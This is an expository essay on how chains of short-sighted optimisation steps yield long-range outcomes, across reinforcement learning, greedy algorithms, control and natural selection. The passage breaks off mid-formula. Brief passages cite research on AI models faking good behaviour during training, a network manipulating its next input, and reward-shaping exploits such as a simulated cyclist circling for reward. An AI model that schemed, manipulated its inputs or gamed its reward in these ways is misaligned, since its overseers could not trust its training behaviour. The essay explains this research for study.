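# Long-range outcomes produced by chains of myopic optimization steps

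## Short-sighted steps, long-run outcomes and what "horizon" means

An agent is *myopic* when it chooses each action only for its immediate or near-term result. Myopic choice is easy because it requires no forecast of later results, and it is common in algorithms, living populations, markets and the training of AI systems. Long chains of myopic steps sometimes produce outcomes far beyond anything considered at a single step. Computer scientists, biologists, economists and AI safety researchers have each encountered this pattern, mostly under different names.

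A trader who buys a thirty-year government bond and plans to sell it next year may have no interest in what happens after the sale, yet the price she pays reflects payments due three decades from now. Natural selection has produced eyes, although it acts on the organisms alive in the present generation and has no information about later ones. In both cases the distant future seems to matter to the system, but it is hard to identify the part to which it matters. The trader's own horizon is about a year, so the other twenty-nine years must come from elsewhere in the market, unless a market's "horizon" is only a figure of speech.

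### Notation

Time runs in steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Write x(t) for the state at step t, meaning everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: the position on a chessboard, the genes in a population, the files on a disk. A *step rule* picks an action a(t) from the present state. A myopic step rule gives each available action an immediate score s and takes the best one:

a(t) = the action a that maximises s(x(t), a)

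The environment then turns the state and the action into the next state,

x(t+1) = F(x(t), a(t)),

with some chance mixed in where the world is random, and the rule applies again. The long-run outcome is x(T), the state after T steps. Nothing in the step rule refers to T. If the chain reaches a remarkable x(T) all the same, the explanation has to lie in the score s, in the environment F, or in whatever history gave them their present form.

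The *process* is the step rule plus everything that links its repeated uses (environment, memory, selection, prices, human operators). *Persistent state* is whatever one step leaves behind for later steps.

What counts as one step is partly a convention. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, defines a step as ending at a reward or at a response from the environment that the agent could take into account. By this definition, a language model that writes four pages without interruption has taken one step, and a model that stops halfway to ask a question and reads the reply has taken two.

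### Four quantities that go by the name of horizon

A horizon is always a distance in time, but the word can refer to several different distances. People arguing about a "short-horizon" system can switch from one to another without anybody noticing.

**The discount factor.** In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, the usual aim is to maximise the *return*:

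G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

Here r(t+1) is the reward that follows action a(t), and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. At γ = 0 only r(t+1) counts, so the agent is completely myopic. A low γ represents impatience, but designers also discount for mathematical reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the infinite sum stays finite and the standard solution methods have strong convergence guarantees. A designer's choice of γ = 0.99 may therefore be weak evidence of what they value.

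A reward of 1 at every step forever, discounted by γ per step, adds up to 1/(1−γ). By the usual rule of thumb, this is the horizon, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to about 10 steps and γ = 0.99 to about 100. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with models learned from data, calls this number the effective planning horizon. Rewards beyond it still count, since for γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps hold only about 63% of the total discount weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) offers a more exact measure, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen share ε of the weight. The weight beyond step n is γⁿ of the whole, so this number is log ε / log γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99, it takes 459 steps to reach 99% of the weight.

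Raising γ can reverse an agent's choice and then reverse it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. The agent takes the left branch when γ is very small or very large, and the right branch in between. An observer therefore could not distinguish a nearly myopic agent from a very far-sighted one by this decision alone.

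**Lookahead depth** is the number of future steps that a rule works out before it acts. A chess program that searches six moves ahead has a lookahead of six, however heavily its designers weight the final result. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an "effective planning window" as the smallest depth W at which a planner that examines only the next W steps still acts optimally over the entire task. W can be much smaller than the task's length T, but for any fixed depth, some task requires a greater one. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes this point about horizons in general, including the implicit horizon that discounting creates.

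Planning further ahead does not always produce better plans. A planner whose model of the world rests on few observations may do best with a smaller discount factor than the one its designers use to evaluate it. Such a planner has two horizons by design, a shorter one for planning and a longer one for evaluation. *POMRL* finds that the best planning horizon lengthens as the data accumulate.

**The window of the training or selection signal.** Step rules usually come from training or selection based on results that arrive within some period after each action. If that period, the window, is one step, later results have no influence on which rules survive. The window can be longer than it looks. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about what motives training might produce, notes that developers commonly give a language model a single reward at the end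 of a task. Every action in the task then has that final reward as its return, so the window covers the whole task.

**How long effects last** is a property of F, the environment, and not of any agent. If a squirrel buries an acorn to eat in winter and never comes back for it, the acorn can grow into an oak that stands for two hundred years.

The squirrel shows one mismatch, since it looks ahead a season at most but the effects of its actions last for centuries. A government might weight the welfare of people in 2100 as heavily as that of people today but be able to forecast only five years ahead, which pairs a discount factor near 1 with shallow lookahead. In their first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and each prediction is scored only on that token. But *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model predicting the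 next move in a written-out chess game does better if it computes how the opponent will respond several moves later, so the computation behind a one-token prediction may extend far into the game.

According to the same essay, however, the transformer, the design behind these models, computes later tokens using intermediate results from earlier ones, and training corrections pass back through the same connections. Training therefore tunes the earlier computation partly to help with later tokens, even if this makes the immediate prediction somewhat worse. The true signal window is then longer than "next-token prediction" suggests.

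### Accumulation and long-range steering

*Accumulation* is when many steps add up to a large effect later on, whether or not anything directs them towards it. For example, students cut across the corner of a lawn to save ten seconds, and by the end of term they have worn a bare track. None of them walked there to make a track, and they would have cut the same corner even if the grass recovered overnight.

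Suppose a woman bakes bread from her grandmother's recipe card, following one line at a time. One step is to rest the dough overnight in a cold kitchen. She does not know why, and she does not think about tomorrow's loaf when she puts the bowl away. But earlier bakers in the family tried a shorter rest, disliked the bread and changed the card. If the long rest had spoiled the loaf, the card would have a different instruction and she would follow that instead. This is an example of *long-range steering*, in which the steps would have been different if their distant consequences had been different.

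She attends only to the next line, so steering does not require whoever takes the step to foresee anything. But distant results must have some way to affect which steps occur. In the notation above, the test is whether a(0), a(1) and the rest would change if the same early actions led to a different x(T) and that difference fed back through whatever history produced the score s. This is often hard to determine, since nobody can rerun the history of a species or a market.

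Most of the interesting cases involve both accumulation and steering, and the task is to determine how much of each. Accumulation alone can explain how a river cuts a canyon, but not the bread or why eyes are good for seeing. Treating everything as steering would suggest that every canyon and lawn track had a hidden planner.

A later benefit can be real without reinforcing the behavior that produced it. In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski considers a network that answers a series of questions and could make the next question easier by answering the current one slightly less accurately. Training strengthens the parts of the network that answered the second question well, but the part that made it easier gets no credit for doing so and is penalized for the worse first answer. The manipulation can persist if the same part happens to do both jobs, but Demski considers this fragile because other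 parts can benefit from the easier question without being penalized.

### Episodic settings and myopic learners

An *episode* is a bounded stretch of interaction, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze, after which the learner's environment is supposed to reset. The boundaries between episodes are less obvious for modern AI systems. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, which need not match one transcript. If a model writes code and then receives a separate reward for reviewing its own mistakes, the review is a different episode, even though it is in the same conversation. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two kinds of episode that can differ in length. The "intuitive" episode is the unit that people naturally pick out, and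 the "incentivized" episode is the span over which training actively pressures the model to optimise.

A setting is episodic when what happens in one stretch does not affect the next, whereas myopia concerns which rewards a learner gives weight to when making a decision. Demski at first equated the two. *Partial Agency* argues that learning is basically episodic, since a learner has to do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback. It also argues that discounting draws a similar but softer boundary, because rewards far enough away count for so little that they might as well belong to another episode. Demski later corrected this by separating the episodic structure of the environment from the myopia of the learner.

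One way to distinguish them is to let w(t, k) be the weight that the decision at step t gives to the reward following the decision at step k. A completely myopic learner has weight 1 where k = t and 0 everywhere else. Ordinary discounting gives present and later rewards weight γ^(k − t). A learner that optimizes only for its current episode has weight 1 up to the episode's end and 0 after it. None of these weights depends on whether the environment actually resets.

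Both myopic and far-sighted agents occur in both episodic and continuing tasks. A chess program that gives up its queen for a mate eight moves later is far-sighted in an episodic task. A program that continually predicts the next reading from a sensor, with no reset, is myopic in a continuing task. It may still remember years of past readings, because myopia concerns only how much weight it gives the future. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone also treat episodic versus continuing tasks and myopic versus non-myopic agents as separate distinctions.

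The distinction matters in practice when a reset fails. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a research post on short-sighted AI, describes a button that pays +1 in the present episode and costs 10 in the next. A learner that gives weight only to the current episode presses it every time and loses 9 per episode from the second one on. A learner that also gives weight to later episodes doesn't press it. With proper resets, no such button could exist and the two learners would behave identically, so a learner can have a long horizon that its behavior doesn't reveal.

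### Myopic training and myopic cognition

*Myopic training* rewards each action only for near-term results. Ordinary reinforcement learning weighs an action's immediate reward against the expected value of everything that follows. Farquhar and colleagues remove the expected future value, so training favours whichever action earns the most immediate reward. They note that this is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, or to an effective horizon of one step. A finished system has *myopic cognition* if its own reasoning aims only at near-term results.

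Myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. A saleswoman on weekly commission may spend years cultivating a client, either because she already had long-term ambitions or because the habits that bring in sales each week also build a career. Farquhar and colleagues say that myopically trained agents can still have policies that work over longer periods, and give the example of language models, which learn from next-token prediction and write coherent paragraphs. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition. Without a definition, one cannot check whether a system has it.

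*How LLMs are and are not myopic* partly fills this gap by distinguishing three properties. A system might not think about the future at all ("cognitive myopia"), place no value on the future ("value myopia"), or take no account of the effects of its own outputs ("consequence-blindness"). The terms are easy to confuse, because myopic cognition, as defined above, is closest to value myopia. A model that thinks ten moves ahead only to predict the next move has myopic cognition, but it does not have cognitive myopia as the essay defines it.

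### Three questions for any mechanism

When a chain of short-sighted steps has a striking long-run result, it helps to ask what persists between the steps, what links a step to its distant consequences, and what would break that link. On the lawn, worn grass persists, but the eventual track does not influence the earlier decisions to cut the corner, so there is no link to break. In the kitchen, the card persists, and the link is the people who ate the bread and could amend the card. That link breaks if they lose access to the card, or if the conditions under which they amended it no longer hold. Suppose the granddaughter moves to a hot country and still leaves the dough out overnight, as the card instructs. The bread comes out worse until somebody who has tasted it crosses out that line.

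## Greedy choices that reach distant goals

A myopic step rule is *greedy* when it never reverses a choice. Some greedy rules provably reach the best possible distant outcome, while others fail even on coin problems that a child can solve. Both kinds are equally short-sighted, so the difference must come from the score or the problem.

### A score that already contains the future

A hiker comes to a junction where a signpost on each path gives the walking time to the hut by that path. She takes the path with the shortest time, does the same at the next junction, and reaches the hut by the fastest route without opening a map. This works because someone else has already measured the paths and looked ahead for her.

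In reinforcement learning, the signposts are a *value function*. Let V*(x) be the highest expected return that any step rule can obtain from state x. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed that these values satisfy an equation linking each state to the states that can follow it:

V*(x) = max over a of E[ r + γ·V*(x′) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state x, x′ is the next state, and E is the average over chance. So the value of a state is the largest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Q*(x, a) denotes the quantity inside the maximum for a particular action a.

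A greedy rule that picks the action with the highest Q*(x, a) only ever compares single steps. To see why it is nevertheless optimal over any horizon, substitute the equation into itself along the path that the rule takes:

V*(x(0)) = E[ r(1) + γ·V*(x(1)) ] = E[ r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·V*(x(2)) ] = …

After n substitutions, V*(x(0)) equals the discounted rewards from the first n greedy steps plus γⁿ·V*(x(n)). If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the last term goes to zero as n grows. The discounted rewards from the greedy rule therefore add up to V*(x(0)), which is by definition the highest total any rule can achieve.

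In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and can step left or right, though stepping left from cell 1 leaves it in place. The only reward is 1 for entering cell 5, which ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Cell 4 has a value of 1, because one step collects the reward. Cell 3 has a value of 0.9, cell 2 has 0.81 and cell 1 has 0.729. In cell 2, a step right scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a step left scores 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, so the agent goes right. This is long-range steering, because the table of values links the agent's choice to a reward that comes two steps after the one it is choosing.

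### How the value travels back

Somebody or something has to fill in the table. *Temporal-difference learning* does it from experience, without waiting to see how an episode ends. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for the state it has just left towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached:

V(x) ← V(x) + α·[ r + γ·V(x′) − V(x) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 1, and the learner walks the corridor from left to right on every pass.

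| After pass | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, only cell 4's estimate changes, because cell 4 borders the reward and the estimates ahead of cells 1, 2 and 3 are still 0. Each later pass carries the value one cell further back, so it reaches cell 1 on the fourth pass. Each update looks only one step ahead, but the table keeps its estimates between passes, so later updates build on earlier ones. With a more typical α of 0.1, cell 1's estimate is only about 0.00007 after the fourth pass, and many more passes are needed. The order of the updates also matters. A learner that stored its steps and replayed them from the last cell to the first would fill the whole table in one pass.

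In a longer corridor, each estimate also picks up the errors of the estimate ahead of it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured this with a simulated combination lock of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They trained two versions of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values with a neural network. One version updates from the next step and the other from 64 steps ahead. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Its individual updates looked about as accurate as those of the 64-step version, but its Q-values were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

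The same team then gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps from simulated robots. No method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely at one that involved moving eight cubes. Updating over several steps at once and choosing subgoals before the movements towards them both improved results on many tasks, but no method mastered everything. Park and colleagues concede that some untried combination of settings might make one-step learning work. But Bellman's equation guarantees only that greedy choice is optimal given the correct table, which a learner may not obtain in any reasonable time.

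### Putting the value into the reward

Designers who don't want to wait for a distant reward often add small bonuses along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. These bonuses can reward behaviour that never reaches the goal. In an example from Klassen's lecture slides (2016), each step has a reward of −1, the goal has a reward of 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward then yields 2 and a step back yields −1, so an agent can gain 1 per round trip by moving back and forth indefinitely. The slides also cite a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

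Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot cause this. Give every state a number Φ(x), its *potential*, and add to the reward for each step

γ·Φ(x′) − Φ(x).

The agent gains a bonus when it moves to a state of high potential and loses it when it leaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. Along a path of T steps, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs and leave γᵀ·Φ(x(T)) − Φ(x(0)). The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, and the first vanishes if the path goes on forever. If episodes end, the potential must be 0 in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Every policy's return then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form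 of added reward can make a worse policy look optimal unless one knows more about the environment.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 everywhere except at the end, each ordinary step earns a bonus of −9 + 10 = 1. An agent that circles forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, for a total of 10. An agent that finishes at once also collects 10, because its last step raises the potential from −10 to 0, so circling has no advantage.

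Now use the optimal value function itself as the potential. The expected reward for action a, bonus included, becomes

E[ r + γ·V*(x′) ] − V*(x) = Q*(x, a) − V*(x).

This is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other, so an agent with γ = 0 acts optimally over the whole task. In cell 2 of the corridor, a step to the right earns 0 and a step to the left earns 0.656 − 0.81 = −0.154. The agent walks to the far end because every wrong step immediately earns a negative reward. The agent's own γ is 0, but the designer used a discount factor of 0.9 to compute the bonus.

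This approach requires the designer to know V* already. Complete myopia also removes the protection that shaping normally offers against errors in the potential, because the potential is the agent's only information about the future. Suppose the designer overrates cell 1 and gives it a potential of 0.95. A learner with γ = 0.9 may learn slowly but can still learn to walk right, since the best policy has not changed. The agent with γ = 0 would get 0 for a step right from cell 2 and 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.81 = 0.045 for a step left, so it turns back and stays at the wall for good.

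*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that handles images and text to guide the choice of potentials. The method can tolerate the model's mistakes because the learner still takes later rewards into account. Proposals to train short-sighted AI systems on human approval use human judgement in place of the value function, but these systems lack this protection against mistakes because they ignore later rewards.

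Instead of changing the reward, a designer can build the potential into the learner's initial Q-values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that this learner makes the same updates throughout as one that receives the bonuses. *A Unified Framework* adds that the two behave identically only if adding a constant to all of a state's action values doesn't change which action they choose, which is true of greedy rules. It also cautions against assuming that the result carries over to neural networks.

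### What a wrong value costs

Learned values are never exactly right. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas which guarantees that small errors cannot make greedy choice arbitrarily bad. If every estimated value is within ε of the truth, an agent that chooses greedily loses at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

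compared with the best possible return. The reasoning takes three lines. Values of next states enter the score multiplied by γ, so each score is off by at most γε. The greedy rule can prefer a worse action only if it overrates that action and underrates the best one, which together can hide a difference of at most 2γε. If it makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to 2γε·(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is the formula above. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of lecture notes, gives the full proof, starting from the error in Q.

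In the corridor, errors smaller than 0.0405 do no harm, because the closest two values the agent ever has to compare, 0.729 and 0.81, differ by twice that. But suppose the estimate for cell 1 is 0.77 and the estimate for cell 2 is 0.769, so that each is wrong by 0.041, just above the threshold. The agent in cell 1 now prefers to stay where it is, so it bumps into the wall forever and loses the entire 0.729. The bound for this ε is 0.738, so the guarantee is nearly exact here.

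The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon lengthens. For an error of 0.01, it allows a loss of up to 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and up to 1.98 at γ = 0.99. The total reward in the corridor is 1, so any policy would satisfy the second bound.

Imperfect values can still be very useful. *SeeQ* (2026) trained a Q-function for robot arms doing long household and assembly tasks. At each step, the robot's existing controller proposes eight short sequences of movements, and the robot performs the one with the highest Q-value. In 24 attempts per task, successes rose from 10 to 22 for hanging a shirt, from 9 to 17 for packing groceries, from 10 to 15 for sealing a lid, and from 5 to 10 for taking apart a LEGO structure. The smaller gains are uncertain with so few attempts, but all four tasks improved.

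### Greedy choice with no estimate of the future

A greedy rule does well on some problems without a value function. For example, to connect a group of towns with the least cable, one can keep adding the shortest link that doesn't close a loop, without ever having to remove an earlier one. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1956 that the finished network uses the least cable possible.

For a wider class of problems, greedy choices come with a weaker guarantee. Suppose a council can afford two libraries and wants as many households as possible to live near one. Site A serves households 3 to 8, site B serves 1 to 5, and site C serves 6 to 10. A council that chooses greedily builds at A first, because six households is the most that any one site serves. Either remaining site then adds only two, for a total of eight, whereas B and C together would have served all ten.

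The greedy council did reasonably well, and its result could not have fallen below a fixed fraction of the best possible. The number of households served has diminishing returns, or is *submodular*, which means that a new library never adds more to a set of libraries than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that if a submodular quantity starts at zero and never falls as items are added, then k greedy picks achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best k picks achieve.

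The proof bounds the gap between the greedy total and the best possible total. Adding all k of the best sites to those already picked would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding those sites separately sum to at least the gap, so at least one of them would gain at least 1/k of it. The greedy pick gains at least as much as that site. Each pick leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, so k picks leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap, which is always below 1/e. For two libraries the guarantee is 75%, and the council got 80%. In 1998 Uriel Feige showed that no fast algorithm, even one that plans ahead, can guarantee a better share than 1 − 1/e for coverage problems like this one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

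Diminishing returns help because an early pick can make later picks less useful but never more useful. Shoes break this condition, since the second shoe adds more once the shopper has the first. Either shoe alone is worth nothing, so a greedy shopper with room for two items buys two pairs of socks instead, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Making change can fail in a similar way. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, a cashier who has to pay 6 and always hands over the largest coin that fits pays 4, 1 and 1, when two 3s would have been enough. But if she has a list of the fewest coins needed for each smaller sum, she can still choose one coin at a time and get the right answer. After a 4 she still owes 2, which takes two more coins, and after a 3 she still owes 3, which takes one, so she hands over the 3. That list is a value function, and it satisfies Bellman's equation when each coin counts as a cost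 of 1. Whether the cashier needs the list depends on the denominations. With American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 she doesn't, because the largest coin that fits is always part of a best answer.

### Getting stuck and taking too long

Many algorithms start from a complete solution and improve it one small change at a time. A delivery driver, for example, might reverse part of her route whenever that shortens the drive, and stop when no single reversal helps. Her route is then a *local optimum*. It may still be much longer than the best route, which she could reach only by accepting a longer route along the way. Programmers deal with this by restarting from random solutions or by accepting an occasional change for the worse. Both methods help in practice, but the driver still can't tell from either how far her route is from the best one.

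A chain of improvements can also be impractically long even when it leads to the right place. Three switches can go through all eight of their settings one flip at a time, in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. If the score rises by 1 at each step in this order, a rule that always accepts the smallest available improvement visits every setting and needs seven flips, although flipping the first switch at the start would have reached the highest score. With 30 switches, the same rule needs over a billion flips to reach a setting that is one flip from the start. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built an example of this type for the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear optimisation problems. The method always reaches the best answer eventually because those problems have no inferior local optima.

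Choosing improvements more cleverly does not always shorten the search. Suppose a host wants to divide quarrelsome guests between two rooms, keeping the worst enemies apart, and moves one guest at a time. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1991 that, for some sets of guests and some starting arrangements, every possible sequence of improving moves is exponentially long. This happens only when some quarrels count vastly more than others. If all quarrels count equally, each move increases the number of separated pairs of enemies by at least one, so the host finishes within as many moves as there are quarrels. Some biologists believe that hard fitness landscapes limit evolution in the same way.

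### A short plan, made again at every step

Engineers often control refineries and vehicles with *receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control. The controller measures the present state, works out the best plan for the next N steps, and carries out only the first action. It then plans again from the new state. A plant can run this way for years even though each plan covers only the next few minutes.

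Whether it runs well is another matter. A controller is *stable* if it brings the system back to its target and keeps it there, and a series of individually optimal short plans can fail to do this. Let x be the distance from the target in a system that doubles its error at every step unless the controller applies a correction u:

x(t+1) = 2·x(t) + u(t)

Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², where x is the error and u is the correction. With a window of one step, the present error is already fixed and the controller can only reduce the penalty on the correction, so its best plan is to do nothing. It reaches the same plan each time it replans, and the error doubles at every step. With a window of two steps, the best first correction is u = −x, which keeps the error constant. A three-step window halves the error at each step, a four-step window multiplies it by 0.4, and an unlimited window multiplies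 it by 0.382.

The remedies are a longer window or a *terminal cost*, which is a penalty on the state the system is in when the plan ends. If the controller adds P·x², where x is the error at the end of its plan, a one-step window is enough to shrink the error for any P above 1. At P = 4.236, the total cost of continuing optimally forever from an error of 1, the one-step controller makes the same corrections as a controller with an unlimited window. An exact terminal cost is a value function expressed in costs instead of rewards.

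Stability proofs generally work by showing that the cost of the plan falls every time the controller plans again. After one step, the controller could keep the rest of its old plan and add one new action at the end. This removes the cost of the step just taken but adds the cost of the new one, which could be larger. A suitable terminal cost prevents that, because it already counts at least the cost of one more step in the old plan's total. A long enough window also works, because a good long plan ends so near the target that one more step adds almost no cost. David Mayne, James Rawlings and colleagues set out the terminal-cost argument in general form in a survey in 2000. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the example above, the proof requires P to be at least 4.236, but any P above 1 would work.

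Game-playing programs combine a short search with a learned value in the same way. Efroni (2018) points out that looking one step ahead is a design choice and may not be the best one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, plays much better when it searches several moves ahead and evaluates the resulting positions with its trained network than when it relies on the network alone. The search corrects some of the errors in the network's evaluations.

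### How much lookahead an environment demands

These cases suggest that some environments need much more foresight than others. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) set out to measure how much, using a deliberately simple planner. At each step, the planner tries every sequence of k actions m times, following each try with random actions until the episode ends. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return.

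With A actions to choose from, the planner's work at each step grows as Aᵏ·m, where k is the number of steps it looks ahead and m is the number of random continuations it averages. This equals A raised to the power k + log_A m. The *effective horizon* is the smallest value of this exponent at which the planner finds the best policy at least half the time. For example, if there are three actions and the planner needs to look one step ahead and average 81 random continuations, the effective horizon is 1 + 4 = 5. The effective planning window, by contrast, excludes rewards beyond the last step examined. Random continuations run to the end of the episode, so distant rewards can affect the choice without any detailed planning.

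The team compared three tasks that last T steps. If only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is about T, and a planner can do little better than try every sequence. If every correct action earns a reward of 1 immediately, the effective horizon is small and barely grows with T. It stays the same if all those rewards arrive together at the end, so a long delay does not by itself require long lookahead. The lookahead needed depends on whether a good first action still raises the average reward when every later action is random.

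To test the measure on environments that researchers use, Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state of 155 deterministic ones: 67 built from Atari games, 55 from the video-game collection Procgen and 33 from the grid worlds of MiniGrid. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. In about two-thirds of these environments, the action that is best when followed by random behavior is also the best action overall, so an agent that greedily picks each action as if all its later ones will be random acts optimally. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found the best policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property and in 15 of the 51 without it. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. A worst-case calculation for three actions and 50 steps gives about 10²⁵ steps of experience, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

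Across the environments that each algorithm solved, the amount of experience predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with what PPO needed and 0.74 with what DQN needed. Predictions from the effective planning window reached 0.69 and 0.58, and worst-case predictions reached 0.24 and 0.15. The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm would succeed within five million steps. That is less impressive for DQN because it solved 117 of the 155 environments, so always predicting success would be right 75% of the time. The researchers also picked the cut-off that worked best on the same environments.

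Reward shaping is a harder test because it changes how difficult a task is without changing the best policy. On 77 reshaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in required experience was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The paper calls these predictions accurate, but for DQN the effective planning window had a higher correlation, 0.70. The measure is also limited because computing it requires a complete table of the environment, and because it leaves out *generalization*, a learner's ability to apply what worked in one state to similar states.

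To test whether the result held outside deterministic environments, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added chance to the same 155 environments by making the previous action repeat a quarter of the time. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* reports that in more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best return. The paper also introduces SQIRL, a learner that explores only at random and looks at most five steps ahead. SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It did as well as the two standard algorithms in 85% of the environments that both solved, and it solved none that both failed. SQIRL had the advantage of settings tuned separately for each environment, and the paper presents it as a tool for understanding the other algorithms, not as a replacement.

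*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes a small case where the greedy rule goes wrong. A runner in a mountain race chooses between a ridge path and a forest path, each of which forks later. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish and the other ends in a chasm. Both forest branches lead to the finish more slowly, with a 3/4 chance of the prize. If the runner assumes that she will choose at random at the fork, the ridge is worth 1/2 and she takes the forest. One more step of lookahead corrects the mistake, because she would choose the quick branch at the fork, which makes the ridge worth 1.

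They call this failure to allow for one's own later choices *incoherence*, and they measured it in 140 small random environments. It tended to be higher where the effective horizon was longer, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the two are related but distinct. To correct it, they retrain the agent on its own behavior, so that it judges each first step by what it would actually do next. They prove that repeating this leads to the best policy if the agent starts with some chance of taking every action.

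The lookahead that a task demands therefore depends on both the environment and what the agent will do afterwards. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same when they started PPO in 82 of their environments from policies learned from human players or on similar tasks. When they recomputed the effective horizon with those policies in place of random continuations, it predicted how much starting from them would help.

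## Natural selection, one generation at a time

Whether a gene spreads or disappears depends on how many copies its current carriers leave, not on its prospects a thousand generations later. This rule is a useful starting point for explaining traits that seem to anticipate the future. For example, some desert plants produce seeds that stay dormant in the ground until a better year, and some bacteria mutate most readily in the genes they will next need to change.

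### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains several types of organism that breed true and reproduce at the same time. Let p_i(t) be the share of type i in generation t, and let w_i be its *fitness*, the average number of surviving offspring per individual. The *replicator equation* gives the type's share in the next generation:

p_i(t+1) = p_i(t) · w_i / w̄(t)

Here w̄(t) is the population's average fitness. A type gains share if its fitness is above this average and loses share if it is below. If one type has a fitness of 1.05 and all the others have a fitness of 1, the ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by 5% per generation, and it goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations.

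Biologists call selection myopic because w_i includes only present reproductive success. Suppose this type cannot survive a severe frost that comes in generation 300. It spreads over the first 299 generations exactly as it would if the frost were never coming. A mutation that protects against the frost gains no advantage from that protection until the frost comes.

The equation leaves out chance. In a real population, some individuals have more offspring than expected from their fitness and others have fewer, so the shares also change at random. This random change is called *genetic drift*, and it is strongest in small populations.

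### Growth rates that multiply

Two hypothetical types live in a place where good and bad years alternate. Type A multiplies by 2.0 in a good year and by 0.4 in a bad one, while type B multiplies by 1.1 every year. A has the higher average, 1.2. But each pair of years multiplies A by 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 and B by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. After 20 generations, A has shrunk to about 0.11 times its starting number, while B has grown to about 6.7 times its own.

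The general rule follows from taking logarithms. A type's numbers after T generations are

N(T) = N(0) · w(0) · w(1) · … · w(T−1),

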